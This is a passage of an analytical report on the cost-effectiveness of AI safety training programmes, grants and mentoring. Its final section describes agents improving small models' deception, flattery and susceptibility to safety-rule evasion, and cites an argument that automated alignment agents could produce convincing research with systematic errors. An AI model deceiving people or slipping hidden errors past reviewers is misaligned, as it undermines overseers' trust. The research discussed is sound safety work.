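The table divides the cost of each kind of support by the number of people who continue, then recalculates it assuming that 80% or 20% of those people are additional. AI Safety Camp participants count as continuing if they first published on AI after the camp. MATS and Apart Research participants count if they have a job in the field. The row for training grants uses the $53,000-a-year figure and generously assumes that every recipient continues.

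| Support | Cost per participant | Share who continue | Cost per continuing researcher | If 80% are additional | If 20% are additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, small budget | $600 | 21% | $2,900 | $3,600 | $14,400 |
| AI Safety Camp, large budget | $3,000 | 21% | $14,400 | $18,000 | $72,000 |
| Apart Research | $230 | 0.6% | $38,000 | $47,000 | $189,000 |
| One-year training grant | $53,000 | 100% | $53,000 | $66,000 | $265,000 |
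| MATS | $40,800 | 75% | $54,400 | $68,000 | $272,000 |

AI Safety Camp is the cheapest if additionality is the same everywhere, but additionality may differ between programmes. With its larger budget and 20% additionality, the camp costs slightly more per additional researcher than MATS does with 80%. Arb Research judged that eight out of 21 people were additional, which implies 38% for the camp. MATS has no comparable estimate. It chooses applicants who already look strong, which suggests a lower figure, but it also gives them far more help.

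The rows also count some of the same people. Someone might attend a hackathon, join a camp and then become a MATS fellow, and all three programmes could count that person's career as a result. The costs exclude mentors' time and participants' lost wages, and the benefits exclude research done during the programme. None of the figures counts an amateur who keeps an ordinary job and goes on to write one good paper a year, unless the paper is their first publication.

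If a programme mainly speeds people up, a donor should count the time gained. Suppose MATS starts each continuing researcher six months earlier. At $54,400 per person, an extra year of work costs about $109,000, compared with $80,000 to fund an existing researcher for a year. MATS would then have to justify the difference by the research fellows do in the programme, or by making them better researchers.

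### People just above and below the line

Research funders in other fields have better evidence, because they often score applications and fund those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it should be very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, compared such applicants for a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped competing for other grants.

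Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) studied junior applicants to the US National Institutes of Health in *Early-career setback and future career impact*. Narrowly missing a grant predicted a more than 10% chance that the applicant would permanently disappear from the agency's grant system. Yet those who persevered later outperformed the applicants who had narrowly won, and the departure of weaker researchers didn't seem to explain the whole gap. Early money therefore appears to keep some people in research, but going without it doesn't necessarily make those who stay worse researchers.

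Grants can also have little effect on output when researchers have other sources of funding. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren estimated that a grant of about $1.7 million from the same agency led to only one additional publication over five years, a rise of 7%. They suggest that unsuccessful applicants found funding elsewhere. An unaffiliated amateur has far fewer alternatives, so a grant might make more difference. But an amateur's salary doesn't depend on the grant, so someone who is refused may still continue the work, only more slowly.

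A study of start-up companies comes closest to comparing grants with mentoring. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee, 2018) used cut-offs in a Chilean programme and found no evidence that cash and shared office space improved a company's performance. When the programme added business training, performance improved significantly. A company isn't a research project, but the result suggests that a grant may do more for an inexperienced person when someone also guides the work.

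AI safety programmes could run the same test with records they already hold. The audit proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off 18 months after the decision, mainly by checking who works full-time on AI safety. It supports this with a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior ones, which often changed as he learned more about them. One of the two who eventually did best was first rated "below average". If selectors can't reliably rank applicants near the cut-off, the two groups make a fair comparison.

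Most programmes are too small to do this alone. Suppose 75% of those narrowly accepted and 60% of those narrowly rejected later work in the field. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 150 people in each group. If a MATS round has 40 suitable people in each group, MATS would need four rounds, whereas several programmes together could reach 150 in one year. The programmes would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores.

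A commenter on the audit preferred to randomise admission among MATS's best applicants, partly because a programme that analysed its old data could quietly drop an unfavourable result. Kidd objected that AI may match human abilities within only a few years, and that admitting slightly worse fellows could do significant harm, especially for the most important mentors. His objection is strong for the top applicants but weaker for the last 20 places, where a lottery would replace choices that selectors already find hard to make.

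### Scarce mentors

The audit cites a review of talent shortages by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. At MATS's minimum of 12 hours of mentoring each, 2,500 people would need 30,000 hours. The field as a whole could provide that, which is about 17 people working full-time for a year. But if only 100 researchers were senior enough to mentor, each would have to give about six hours a week all year, plus any time spent reading applications or drafts.

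The graduates also outnumber the roughly 1,100 staff that the 2025 survey counted in all AI safety organisations, so many will have to work elsewhere unless the field grows very quickly. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, managers, grant-makers and people who can build organisations. If she is right, training more junior researchers may do little to increase the number of useful contributors, although some who return to ordinary jobs could continue their research in their spare time.

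Programmes have found ways to use less of senior researchers' time. SPAR accepts people who have never mentored before and offers them guidance, so a recent MATS fellow can supervise a beginner. Kairos is hiring research managers to support its newer mentors. Mentors also get help with their own projects, so supervising doesn't only take time away from their research. A beginner who reproduces a result or writes software may save a mentor several hours, but one who needs constant correction takes up more time than they save. A less experienced mentor also may not notice when a whole project is based on a mistake.

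### Isolation, contacts and savings

Grant recipients work alone unless they already have people to talk to, and they could spend a year on an idea that a specialist could have refuted in the first week. AI Safety Camp does better at connecting people. The median respondent to Arb Research's survey had been in touch with five other participants after the camp ended. Funders could add a few paid hours with a specialist to each grant, or encourage recipients to join a part-time project. But some people work well alone, and a compulsory programme would take away some of the freedom the grant was meant to give them.

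Contacts also affect who gets support. A commenter on the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund pointed out that many recipients of its remaining money would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, because the field is so small. MATS requires two referees, although it contacts them only if the applicant gets past the first stage. Open applications and hackathons reduce the advantage of having contacts, because an unknown person can be judged on a proposal or a weekend's work, but they can't remove it, since someone with friends in the field also knows which questions its researchers currently care about.

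Savings matter less in the mentored programmes than in contests. MATS pays a stipend of $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, plus housing. The audit's author notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and takes this as a sign that many were determined enough to enter the field anyway. But the other 70% didn't say this, so the money probably widened the range of people who could attend. Someone with children or a mortgage may still be unable to leave a job for three months, and for them SPAR or a grant for one day a week is more realistic than a generous full-time place.

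### Outside researchers and AI agents

Many beginners' projects involve training a small model to behave better and then testing it. AI agents can now do this kind of work cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get round safety rules.

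Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a description of it and ran it for about 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on several public benchmarks, and the agents could see each other's methods and scores before trying again. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

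In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, for comparison with the agents. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on every problem, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

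Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The agents could see how their ideas performed and keep improving them, which the human researchers couldn't do. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its advantage over a single attempt could be luck. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), calls the human methods "one-shot" and has a more cautious title. A fairer test would let people run experiments for the same 48 hours, or allow the agents only one attempt.

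Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent used about $4 of computing an hour for its own reasoning. One person working for eight hours cost $1,200, and five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the cost of the processors used for training. An outsider who offers to try standard training methods on an existing benchmark now has little to add.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with one as in 30 where they chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research, most of it written by people, so the experiment tested only whether it mattered who chose the starting point, not whether the agents could manage without human ideas.

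People still decided which behaviours to measure and how. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods failed to generalise, so the result depended on having several good tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Outsiders could help with the benchmarks by finding situations that the existing tests miss. A nurse or a tax adviser may know better than an alignment researcher what a plausible but dangerous answer would look like in their own work.

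The study deliberately avoided alignment problems whose answers are hard to score, such as eliciting latent knowledge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on such problems could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This increases the need for independent criticism, but amateurs may not be able to supply it, because most beginners will miss an error that specialists miss. An outsider has the best chance of finding such an error when the argument depends on a subject they know well, such as statistics, law or the mathematics behind a proof.

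Cheap agents may also change what a small grant should pay for. Running five of them for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of processors. An amateur with a good question could therefore run experiments that once took months of evenings, and might need computing credits more than a stipend. They would still have to choose a worthwhile question and recognise when an impressive score is meaningless, and learning those skills takes a mentor's time.
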